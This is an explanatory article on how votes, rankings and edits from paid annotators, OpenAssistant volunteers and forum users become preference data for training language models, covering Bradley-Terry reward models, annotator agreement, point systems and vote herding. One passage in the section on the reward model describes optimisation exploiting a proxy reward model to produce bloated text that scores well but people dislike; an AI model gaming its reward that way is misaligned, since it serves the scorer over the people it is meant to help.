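# Incentives and Data Quality in Community-Sourced Human Feedback for Language Models

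## How people's judgements become a training signal

Community-sourced human feedback is the votes, rankings, written examples, comments and edits that people supply about the output of language models, and that developers use to train those models further. Contributors are the people who supply this feedback, paid or unpaid. Some are annotators, workers who receive labelling tasks from a company. Others volunteer for open projects, vote on forum answers, or click a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply in passing.

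A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but no particular tendency to answer questions well. Nobody has written a formula for a good answer, but people can often recognise one, so developers need their feedback. The standard method for training a model on these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

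### Forms of feedback

The usual template for RLHF comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who wrote ideal answers, called demonstrations, for a set of about 13,000 training prompts. The language model learned to imitate these answers. For a second set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt.

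A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt the contributor judged better. Four ranked responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Because those 36 pairs all come from one ranking, they carry much less information than 36 separate opinions would. When the team shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the model being trained memorised its examples in a single pass, so the team had to treat each ranking as one unit.

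Comparisons became the main form of feedback largely because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. Ratings, such as a thumb up or down or a score from one to five, are even simpler to collect. But Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Bridging the Gap* that reducing a complex text to one number can be a hard and ill-defined task for people, and that the numbers may not separate responses of similar quality. Some interfaces ask how strongly the voter prefers one response. An early one at Anthropic had eight steps and no option for a tie. According to Lambert, in the *Preference Data* chapter of a textbook on RLHF, the project reduced each judgement to a win or loss before training, so a strong preference counted the same as a faint one. A vote also records only which response the voter preferred, even when both are wrong.

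Edits and written comments record details that votes don't. If a translation reads "The worst food in the world are Portuguese" and a contributor changes "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is", the edit shows which words were wrong and what should replace them. But edits and comments take more work from contributors, and they are harder to use with training methods built around pairwise comparisons.

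### From choices to scores

People cannot judge every response that a model produces during training, so developers fit a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. To learn from preference pairs it needs a rule that links scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

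Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. The left-hand side is the probability that a contributor who sees $x$ prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The function $r$ gives each response its score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

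In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The notes for *Lecture 8* list where it fails: preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the material is complex (A over B, B over C, C over A), and have several dimensions that the formula reduces to one.

Training the reward model means choosing its internal numbers, written $\theta$, so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the loss:

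$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

The sum runs over all $n$ preference pairs, indexed by $i$, and $r_\theta$ is the score under the current settings. Suppose the reward model already scores one response 2 points above another. A vote that agrees with this ranking adds 0.13 to the sum, while one that disagrees adds 2.13, about seventeen times as much. A mistaken vote on a clear case therefore has a strong effect on the model.

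In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The target is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over prompts and the responses $\pi$ gives them, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood before this step, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far the two have moved apart, and $\tau$ the weight on that drift. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why a proxy that is accurate on average can still mislead: optimisation seeks out the responses that the reward model overrates, including kinds of response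 that were rare or absent in the original votes. The result can be repetitive or bloated text that scores well and that people dislike. A shortcut, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it offers no escape from bad votes.

### Where human feedback stands in 2026

Human votes now share this stage of training with other signals. In AI feedback, a capable language model picks the better response instead of a person, which costs far less but introduces any biases the model has. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. Liu and colleagues regard such checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback, since they apply only where the output can be verified objectively and leave out tone, style and much of what makes an answer helpful. Rubrics fall between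 the two. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes them as splitting quality into explicit criteria, which an AI judge scores one by one.

People still write many of those criteria. On a project for the data company Mercor, several hundred contractors wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading lists, spending several hours on each task, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). People also still compare responses, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference selection" among the jobs for crowd workers. The relative weight that leading developers give to human and AI preferences is unknown. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it. Public evidence on how contributors behave therefore comes mostly from older work and open projects.

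### Accuracy, diversity and reliability

The value of a set of judgements depends on its accuracy, diversity and reliability. Accuracy is how closely a recorded judgement matches the truth or, in matters of taste, what the contributor would think after careful reading. Diversity is how much of the relevant range of people, languages, topics and opinions the feedback covers. Reliability is how consistently the same person, or a comparable group, would give the same judgement.

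Feedback data can easily have one of the three qualities, reliability, accuracy or diversity, without the others. For example, a question about a safe dose of a painkiller might have two answers, one short and correct, the other long, fluent and wrong. If fifty students from the same class all choose the long answer, and would do so again next week, the data is reliable but neither accurate nor diverse. If a hurried user happens to click the short answer, that record is accurate, but the user might not make the same choice a second time. If a thousand people in forty countries click without reading, the data comes from a diverse group but contains hardly any of their opinions.

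Reliability is the easiest to measure, because it needs no correct answers. The usual figure is inter-annotator agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But two people choosing at random between two responses already agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

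$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect from chance. With $p_e$ at 0.5, 72.6% becomes a kappa of 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The correction bites harder when one label dominates. If two annotators each mark 90% of responses harmless at random, they match 82% of the time, and an impressive-looking 85% agreement is worth a kappa of only 0.17. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups.

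However, agreement between annotators is poor evidence of accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and its members agreed with each other more often than the screened group did, 77.3% of the time. An annotator can also be consistent while answering a different question from the one the collector meant to ask. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Agreement also doesn't show whose preferences are missing from the data. The InstructGPT data was over 96% English, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

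### Careless votes and shared leanings

Suppose 80% of the people who read two responses carefully prefer A to B. That share corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of $\ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$. Now suppose a fifth of all votes are apathetic, meaning the voter made no real attempt to compare the responses, and treat those votes as coin flips. The careful votes contribute $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ to A's share and the coin flips contribute $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$, so the observed share is 74% and the gap falls to $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$.

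Random votes won't put B ahead of A in the long run, but they shrink the measured preference for A. If a fifth of votes are random, even an answer that every careful reader prefers gets only 90% of the vote, so the log-odds gap between two answers can't exceed 2.20. The clearest preferences shrink the most. For an answer that 95% of careful readers prefer, the gap falls from 2.94 to 1.82. In the optimisation step, this weakens the pull towards the better answer while the penalty for drift stays the same.

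More votes help only partly with this kind of noise. The result would usually fall within nine points of 74% with a hundred votes, and within one point with ten thousand. More votes will not move it back to 80%, but a collector who knows the fraction of coin flips can calculate the original figure. Pooling even a few votes helps in practice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers had erred independently, the majority would have reached about 81%. The shortfall suggests that they tended to miss on the same items, perhaps because those pairs were close calls or because the labellers shared a bias.

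A bias that voters share is a more serious problem than random voting. If the coin-flippers in the 80% example instead always pick the longer response, B, then A's share drops to 64% and the gap to 0.58. If half the voters do this, A's share is 40%, the gap turns negative, and further votes would only make the wrong answer more precise. Coin flips are also unrelated to the text, so a reward model can't learn anything from them, but it can learn to favour length and apply that preference to every prompt it scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a taste for long answers and a preference for fluent wrong ones among the common errors in preference data.

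Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency ran in particular directions, so it was not much like coin-flipping. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The first figure slightly overstates the effect of inconsistency, because some majorities would flip just from having fewer votes. Still, the coin-flip calculation is best read as a low estimate of how much inconsistency distorts the results.

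### Effort the collector cannot see

Careful reading takes time, which lowers the hourly earnings of annotators paid per comparison. An annotator who spends two minutes on each comparison finishes 30 in an hour, while one who spends five seconds finishes 720. Both leave the same kind of record, a click on the left or the right, so the collector can't see how carefully either of them read.

In many jobs an employer can judge the work by inspecting the product, but a preference judgement often has no correct answer to check it against. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, reports that its comparisons had no unambiguous correct answer, especially when the responses were similar, and that low agreement made quality control harder for the company supplying the labels. On a pair that splits careful readers 80–20, someone flipping a coin sides with the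 majority half the time and a careful reader sides with the minority one time in five, so a single vote reveals almost nothing about the person who cast it. Collectors can mix in check questions with known answers, or estimate each contributor's reliability from the pattern of their votes, but both methods need many answers from the same person. Testing the finished model on the same pool of people doesn't show whether their judgements were good, since a model that has learned their quirks will please them.

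Contributors' rewards vary widely. Volunteer projects may award reputation points, which are tied to an account and often count towards a leaderboard or unlock privileges, or they may just credit contributors by name. Chatbot users get the service itself, sometimes free, and vote while using it. Annotators are paid, and specialists can earn a lot. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Some people want to influence what the model tells everyone else, which gives them a reason to read closely but also to vote for the answer they want others to see, whether or not they think it is better.

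## Points, levels and leaderboards in the OpenAssistant project

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that began in January 2023 to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, and it rewarded contributors with reputation points. Volunteers wrote thousands of conversations, some as the user and others as the assistant, and judged one another's work. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI research, hosted the code. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher et al., 2023) describes the first three months, when more than 13,500 people took part. The models they trained are now only of historical interest, but the team published its rules, settings and data, so the project is a good case for studying how a points system works in practice.

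### The five collection steps

Each conversation began with a prompt and branched because several people could answer the same message. The team called the result a conversation tree. The appendices to *OpenAssistant Conversations* give a target of nine messages per tree, though the settings changed during the project. Nine messages are enough for one prompt, two answers, one follow-up to each answer, and two answers to each follow-up.

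The team split the work into small tasks so that even a volunteer who stayed for only five minutes could contribute something usable. Volunteers could choose a type of task or let the site pick one at random, with more weight on the types the project needed most.

The first step was to write an opening prompt. The guidelines asked for real-life questions, varied phrasing and no near-copies of the contributor's own earlier prompts.

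In the second step, three other volunteers labelled the prompt. They marked whether it was spam or broke a rule (for example, by containing hate speech or personal information), and rated how good, creative, humorous, polite and harmless it was.

Volunteers then wrote replies as either the assistant or the person asking. Playing the assistant was the hardest job on the site, because the guidelines told writers to give only information they could back up with credible sources, and many answers needed outside research. Replies from the person asking had no strict quality standard, but the team wanted them to vary, for example by requesting clarification or changing direction.

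In the fourth step, reviewers labeled the replies in the same way as the prompts. They had to check the facts and skip a reply if they couldn't tell whether it was right.

Finally, volunteers ranked the competing answers by dragging them into order. The instructions in LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* required first that an answer do what the prompt asked and contain no factual errors. An answer that admitted ignorance belonged below a correct one but above a wrong one. Volunteers could also mark every answer as factually incorrect.

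Most of the work was judging messages. With three reviews per message and three rankings per set of answers, a nine-message tree needs 27 labelling tasks and nine ranking tasks, a total of 36, compared with nine writing tasks. Volunteers had no task for correcting someone else's message, unlike contributors to Aya, a multilingual project that also awarded points.

### From prompt to finished tree

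Software tracked each message tree through a series of states. LAION's *Get Message Tree State* lists ten states. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, the final release, from November 2023, gives the number of trees in seven of them.

| State | What it means | Trees in the final release |
|---|---|---|
| Initial prompt review | Volunteers are labelling the opening prompt | 4,319 |
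| Prompt lottery | The prompt is waiting for selection | 44,550 |
| Growing | Volunteers are adding and labelling replies | 3,102 |
| Ranking | Volunteers are putting answers in order | 20 |
| Ready for export | The tree is finished | 13,854 |
| Aborted, low grade | The tree stopped because its messages were poor | 1,708 |
| Halted by moderator | A moderator or an automatic rule stopped it | 3,089 |

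The other three cover trees waiting their turn for ranking, trees ready for scoring and trees whose scoring failed. One automatic rule halted a tree once more than 25 people had skipped replying to one of its messages.

The lottery existed because volunteers liked writing prompts and produced far more than volunteers could answer. The site drew a limited number to continue, and the rest waited. Köpf and colleagues describe the draw as coming before the review, but the released files include waiting prompts that had already passed review, so at least some were reviewed first. In the April 2023 data, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees were a single prompt in the lottery, and only 10,968 were complete. Nearly a third of the project's 161,443 messages were therefore unanswered prompts.

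Writing a prompt earned fewer points than answering one, but volunteers still wrote too many prompts. The difference in points may have been too small to make up for the extra work of answering, volunteers may have cared more about what they enjoyed, or a prompt may have taken so little time that it still earned many points per minute. Whatever the reason, the team needed to limit the number of prompts as well as award fewer points for them.

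Rankings could conflict, so the team merged them with a voting method called ranked pairs, or Tideman's method. For each pair of answers, it counts how many people preferred one to the other. It then accepts these results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. Suppose nine people rank answers A, B and C, and that seven prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the method accepts A over B, then B over C, and skips C over A, giving the order A, B, C.

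With only three rankers, a cycle among three answers (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) means every pair was decided two to one, so only a tie-break can settle the order. When a prompt had just two answers, the method amounts to a majority vote. The released files record only each answer's position in the merged ranking, so an answer that won two votes to one looks the same as a unanimous winner.

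### How contributors earned and lost points

Contributors earned points for every completed task, and more for harder tasks. The points counted towards a contributor's level, which showed how long and how actively they had taken part, and towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Levels brought no privileges, but Köpf and colleagues suggested that levels might one day give contributors first pick of the more engaging tasks.

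A large share of the points came later and depended on other people's judgments. Writers gained points for an assistant reply if reviewers judged that it wasn't spam and if rankers placed it high. They could lose points if reviewers labelled it spam or a consensus of contributors voted it down.

The following example uses invented point values. Suppose an assistant reply earns 4 points on submission, 4 more when reviewers accept it, and then 8 if it ranks first or 2 if it ranks second. The writer loses 6 points if reviewers mark the reply as spam. On Monday, Ana spends 20 minutes finding out why bread dough fails to rise, writes an answer, and gets 4 points. On Tuesday, three reviewers accept it, and she gets 4 more. On Saturday, two of three rankers prefer it to the only other answer, and she finishes with 16. Three-quarters of her points depended on other people's opinions of her answer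 and arrived one to five days after she wrote it. If the reviewers had rejected the reply as spam, she would have finished with minus 2 points.

Deferring the points removes the incentive to submit rubbish, which is an advantage over rewarding every click. It also means that contributors don't know while writing how many points they will earn, so a person who wants a high score has some reason to take care. How strong that reason is depends on the size of the rewards and the time each answer takes.

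Ben, in the same invented example, spends four minutes on each answer. His answers are passable, so reviewers accept them, but they always rank second. Each earns him 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 points. In an hour he writes fifteen and collects 150 points, while Ana writes three and collects 48. If reviewers rejected a share $q$ of Ben's answers as spam, his hourly total would be

$$15\,\big[10(1-q) - 2q\big] = 150 - 180q$$

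which stays above Ana's 48 until $q$ reaches 57%. The alternative is to raise the prize for first place, which would have to be above 42 points for Ana to overtake him. And nobody in this example has judged anything wrongly: the reviewers were right that Ben's answers were acceptable and the rankers were right that they were worse. He wins because the leaderboard adds up points and takes no account of time.

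### Effort, quality or pleasing the raters

The points given for completing a task depended on the type of task, not on the effort a contributor put in. Köpf and colleagues set them higher for assistant replies because those took more work, but a contributor who did no research received the higher points too.

The deferred points rewarded approval, which matches quality only if the raters have checked the answers. If the rankers on the bread question had preferred a confident wrong answer to Ana's, the writer of the wrong answer would have got the 8 points for first place. Points can't correct this mistake, since they are calculated from the same judgements as the training data. If it happened often, writers would also learn that sounding confident earns points.

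Raters had their own incentives. LAION's *Get Leaderboard*, a page of the project's software documentation, lists the counts that the site kept next to each person's score. For messages, the site counted how many a person had written and how many of those reviewers had accepted. For rankings, it kept a total and a count of "good" ones, which the page doesn't define but which probably means rankings that matched the merged result. For labels, it kept only totals. If the score followed these counts, a reviewer who labelled fifty replies without reading them got the same credit as one who labelled fifty and checked every fact, even though those labels decided which messages survived and which writers got their deferred points. Rewarding "good" rankings would give people a reason to predict the majority as well as a reason to read, a problem that peer prediction tries to solve.

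The site's guidelines instructed writers to be concise and rankers not to judge by length. But the page for writing assistant replies had a progress bar under the text box that, according to the appendices, was meant to encourage longer messages. The bar may have added to the usual bias towards long answers.

Pasting in text from ChatGPT was the easiest way to earn points for the best-rewarded task, since it took seconds and produced text fluent enough to please a hurried rater. The guidelines forbade it. The team banned people it caught, deleted their contributions, and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". These measures would catch only careless cheats, and the researchers acknowledged that some generated text had probably got through. Nobody knows how much of the pasting was for points, and some people may have thought they were helping.

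### The Trollboard

Volunteers far outnumbered moderators, who couldn't read everything, so the team built a second leaderboard, the Trollboard, that only moderators could see. It ranked people by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received. Moderators looked into the accounts near the top and could delete a single message or everything a person had written.

Köpf and colleagues call the Trollboard effective but don't report how many of the people it flagged were misbehaving. One likely weakness is that prolific contributors attract more complaints. If the board ranked people by total complaints, someone who drew complaints on 30 of 1,000 messages would rank above a troll who drew one on each of 20 messages. If moderators read the messages before deleting them, a false alarm like this wastes only their time. An organised group could also push an honest contributor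 up the board by voting against them.

### What the project produced

By April 2023, volunteers had completed over 625,000 tasks and given 461,292 quality ratings, nearly three per message. Of the 161,443 messages, 8,576 came from language models and were labeled as such.

The best evidence about quality control concerns abusive text. The researchers ran Detoxify, a program that scores messages for toxicity, on 74,781 messages in five languages. The 3,422 messages that reviewers or moderators had deleted averaged 4.6% on its toxicity scale, and the 71,359 that stayed averaged 1.0%. Deleted messages also scored higher in the other five categories, including insults, threats and sexually explicit content. The deletions removed 4.6% of the messages and about 18% of the total toxicity score, calculated by multiplying each average by its number of messages.

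So the community was removing worse messages than it kept, at least as measured by toxicity. The result is less informative about accuracy. Most deleted messages weren't toxic, and volunteers removed some for factual errors or bad grammar. Others were deleted only because a message above them in the tree was. In the final release, a common reason for deletion was a wrong language tag. The toxicity result also isn't good evidence that points improved quality, because reviewers and moderators removed the messages and could have done so without a leaderboard.

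Training gave mixed results. The team first trained a version of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, to imitate the volunteers' answers, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model built from the rankings. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on a set of standard language tests from 68.03 to 68.51. In contests judged by another language model, its rating rose from 979 to 1,068, giving it about a 63% chance of beating the earlier version. But its score fell from 0.52 to 0.51 on a collection of tests from OpenAI, and from 0.20 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a programming test. OpenAI's InstructGPT had shown larger and more uniform gains from reinforcement learning.

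The researchers' plausible explanation was that OpenAssistant's reward model was trained on rankings of answers people had written, while InstructGPT's was trained on rankings of the model's own answers. OpenAssistant's reward model therefore had to score machine-written text, which it hadn't seen in training. This problem would arise even if the volunteers ranked carefully. The team had collected the rankings partly for spam filtering and quality control, and reused them because they were already available.

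A version of Falcon, another open model, trained only on the top-ranked conversations, reached a rating of 1,192 in the AI-judged contests, above ChatGPT's 1,110. On the OpenAI tests it scored 0.26, against 0.44 for a version trained on a mixture of OpenAssistant and other data. The rankings may have favoured pleasant answers over correct ones, but the gap could also be due to the mathematics and programming examples in the mixture.

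### A few heavy contributors

A few people did much of the work. Köpf and colleagues warned that these heavy contributors' values and interests were likely to be over-represented, so the total of 13,500 volunteers overstates the dataset's diversity. One measure of this concentration is the effective number of contributors, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of messages that person $i$ wrote. In an invented example, if 10 of 100 contributors write half the messages and the other 90 write the rest, with equal shares within each set, the effective number is 36. If rating were similarly concentrated, a few people would decide, by their own tastes, which newcomers earned their deferred points.

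Leaderboards may have encouraged this, since people have to keep contributing to stay on an all-time board. Daily and weekly boards give newcomers a better chance. But a few enthusiasts do most of the work in many volunteer projects, with or without points, and the published data aren't enough to separate that general tendency from the effect of the leaderboards.

The team also surveyed 270 contributors. Their median age was 26, and 89.1% identified as male, but their education and experience with AI varied much more. Over 95% were glad to have contributed, 62% found the tasks enjoyable, and 41% found them repetitive. The respondents were about 2% of all contributors and had answered an announcement on the project's Discord server, so the survey probably missed most people who tried the site once and left.

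Language coverage depended heavily on publicity. The April release of OpenAssistant contained 71,956 messages in English and 43,061 in Spanish, together 71% of the total. Spanish had so many messages because prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community had promoted the project.

Smaller languages also had trouble completing conversation trees, because a tree can't be finished until enough people who read the language have answered, reviewed and ranked its messages. In the final release, 64,513 of the 85,115 English messages were in finished trees, compared with 24 of 1,635 in Korean and one of 763 in Swedish. A lone Swedish contributor could write many prompts without ever getting a complete conversation, and would have waited a long time for any points that depended on other Swedish readers.

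### What the points themselves achieved

Köpf and colleagues present points and leaderboards as one of two main pillars of quality control, with manual moderation as the other. They had no comparison group, since every volunteer worked on a site with points. All volunteers also had the same guidelines, reviewers and moderators, and the settings and interface changed during collection. The survey's satisfaction questions didn't cover points. The data therefore can't show whether points improved the work, had no effect, or brought in more messages of lower quality.

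A fairly simple experiment could have separated these possibilities. The team could have hidden the points and leaderboards from a random half of new volunteers, then asked experts to grade a sample of answers and labels from both halves without knowing which half each came from. The team could also have counted how many people in each half came back a month later.

Activity fell sharply after the spring. The site collected 161,443 messages in its first 86 days, about 1,900 a day, and only 47,141 in the following 207 days, about 230 a day. Publicity had brought in many of the early volunteers, so some decline was likely regardless of the rewards. But the points and leaderboards didn't keep contributions near their early level. In an October 2023 GitHub post, one user wrote that many contributors had lost interest and left after doing a significant amount of work.

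Kilcher, the project's founder, announced its end in a video on October 24. According to Willison's summary in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team considered the project a success because other groups had used the dataset in training, but could no longer justify the overhead of the infrastructure and the moderation teams.

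## Forum votes and reputation as ready-made preference data

OpenAssistant had to recruit people to write answers and rank them, but online forums had been collecting both for years. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, best known for the programming site Stack Overflow. Reddit is a collection of discussion boards called subreddits. On both, people post questions, others reply, and readers vote the replies up or down. The voters meant to help other readers find good answers, but two answers to the same question with different vote totals have the same form as a preference pair, and researchers have turned millions of these pairs into training data.

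### Reputation points and karma

Stack Overflow keeps a running total of reputation points for each account. Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the company's private version of the site, gives the main rules:

| Event | Change in reputation points |
|---|---|
| A reader votes up a question or answer | Author +10 |
| The questioner accepts an answer | Author +15, questioner +2 |
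| A reader votes down a question | Author −2 |
| A reader votes down an answer | Author −2, voter −1 |
| A post receives six spam or offensive flags | Author −100 |

Votes and suggested edits can add at most 200 points a day, so an answer that gets 50 up-votes in a day earns its author no more than one that gets 20. Unlike OpenAssistant's levels, the points unlock privileges, and contributors with the most points get many of the moderators' tools.

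Up-votes affect an author's reputation much more than down-votes do. A co-founder of the site explained in Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018) that the small penalty for down-votes was meant more to warn other readers than to punish authors. An answer with three up-votes and ten down-votes has a score of −7 but still earns its author 10 reputation points. An author's reputation is therefore a poor guide to any one answer, and the preference datasets use the votes on the answer instead.

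Voters also lose one point when they vote down an answer. A student project at Stanford University (2010) argued that this makes people save down-votes for answers they strongly believe are wrong. Reddit users lose no points for down-voting, so a low score there may just mean that readers disagreed.

Reddit's equivalent of reputation is karma, which only approximately reflects up-votes, according to Reddit help pages quoted by Android Authority. Some subreddits require newcomers to have a minimum amount before they can participate. MakeUseOf's advice for gaining karma quickly is to post funny or unusual things in the biggest subreddits, which has little to do with answering questions correctly.

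### Turning votes into pairs

A team at Anthropic, Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each Stack Exchange answer a score:

$$s = \mathrm{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + a$$

Here $u$ is the answer's vote total, and $a$ is 1 if the questioner accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with a negative total got a score of −1. The team then picked two answers to the same question with different scores and recorded the higher-scoring one as better, which produced 5.8 million training pairs.

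Because the scale is logarithmic, each further point takes about twice as many votes, so acceptance raises an answer's score as much as doubling its votes. Every total from 90 to 180 rounds to 7, so two unaccepted answers with 90 and 180 votes can't form a pair. At the bottom of the scale, a single vote separates a score of 0 from a score of 1, and a pair decided by that one vote counts the same in training as a pair decided by hundreds.

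For Reddit, the researchers chose about 50 subreddits and treated the comment with more up-votes in each pair as the better one, regardless of when each was posted. This gave them another 1.1 million pairs, and Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism supplied 1.4 million more.

The team first trained the reward model on all these pairs, then on a much smaller set of comparisons for the task at hand. The initial training helped most when task comparisons were scarce. With 500, it clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters, and with 5,000 the benefit was smaller.

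But training on the forum rankings themselves didn't transfer as well as splitting each pair into two training examples, one labeling the winner good and the other labeling the loser bad. Splitting the pairs raised accuracy on the later tasks by about five percentage points with 500 comparisons and two points with 5,000. The researchers suggest that a model trained on rankings learns the forum's particular ordering and then has to unlearn it. To test this, they put 676 meaningless symbols in an arbitrary order and trained models first on scrambled versions of that order, then on the correct one. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, models did worse with the first round of training than without it.

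The first round also worked reliably only if the model learned to imitate the winning answers at the same time. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on the votes alone picks up trivial cues, such as length.

### Why the time of posting matters

Suppose someone asks a cooking forum how to rescue an oversalted soup. Answer A appears after five minutes, and answer B, which is better, appears after five hours. A thousand people read the thread, but 800 of them leave before B appears. One in ten readers votes for A, which gives it 100 votes. One in five of the 200 people who see B votes for it, which gives it 40. A simple vote count would rank A above B, even though B won votes from twice the share of its readers. Under the Stack Exchange rule, A would score 7 and B would score 5.

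The makers of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023) dealt with this by keeping a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. If $n$ is the number of people who saw a comment and $p$ the share who voted for it, the reasoning is

$$n_B\,p_B > n_A\,p_A \quad\text{and}\quad n_B \le n_A \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_B > p_A$$

They would have thrown out the soup pair. If B had received 120 votes from its 200 readers, they would have kept the pair, with B as the winner. They also required every post to have a score of at least 10 and every comment at least one up-vote. The result was 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits on subjects from baking to legal advice. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and has between one and ten million rows.

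The timing rule discards every case in which the first answer was also the best, so all the winners in the dataset are later comments. If later comments tend to differ in some way, perhaps by responding to earlier ones, a reward model could learn to score that trait highly even when it doesn't improve the answer.

The assumption that fewer people saw the later comment can also fail. Reddit shows the highest-scoring comments first by default, as *What Is Reddit?* explains, so a late comment that overtakes an early one gets more attention from then on. When a user raised this in Hugging Face's *Is sorting method considered during data collection?* (2023), the dataset's makers replied that a late winner must have overcome its disadvantage at some point, even if it benefited from its position afterwards. That's reasonable, but a handful of votes might have been enough for it to overtake the earlier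 comment.

### Votes that follow earlier votes

An early up-vote can attract more votes in two ways. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes a loop in which up-votes move a comment up the page, where more people see it and vote on it. An early up-vote may also change what readers think of the comment. Ordinary voting records can't isolate either effect, because comments with high scores may simply be good.

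Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, avoided this by assigning ratings at random. Over five months they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit, giving some a favourable start and others an unfavourable one. According to MIT News, the next person to see a favoured comment was 32% more likely to vote it up than if the researchers had left it alone, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Comments given an unfavourable start drew more down-votes but also more up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting the score, and the two roughly cancelled out.

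At least part of the favourable start's effect was a change of opinion, because the same groups of users voted more favourably than they otherwise would have. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor reports little evidence that the favourable start drew in a more generous set of voters.

This matters for preference data because one stray vote can give two equally good comments different scores. Askell and colleagues' rounding of Stack Exchange scores gives some protection. For answers with many votes, a 25% boost adds 0.32 before rounding, so it would change the final score only about a third of the time. Their Reddit pairs had no such protection. Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem, because later voters have seen the earlier total, so their votes aren't independent.

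Muchnik and colleagues found the effect for politics, culture and society, and business, but not for IT, economics, general news or fun. Votes on programming answers may therefore be less vulnerable to it, although commenting on IT news is rather different from trying to fix a program.

### Badges and the votes they buy

Stack Overflow also gives contributors badges, which appear beside their names. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) studies two that reward voting. Civic Duty requires 300 votes of any kind. Electorate requires 600 votes on questions, and at least one question vote for every four answer votes.

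The researchers had the site's full activity log from July 2008 to December 2010. For each badge, they took every user who had been active for at least 60 days before and after earning it, then lined up the users' histories by the day they earned it. Voting rose substantially before that day and dropped back to near its old level almost immediately afterward. Users approaching the Electorate badge also cast fewer votes on answers while they concentrated on questions.

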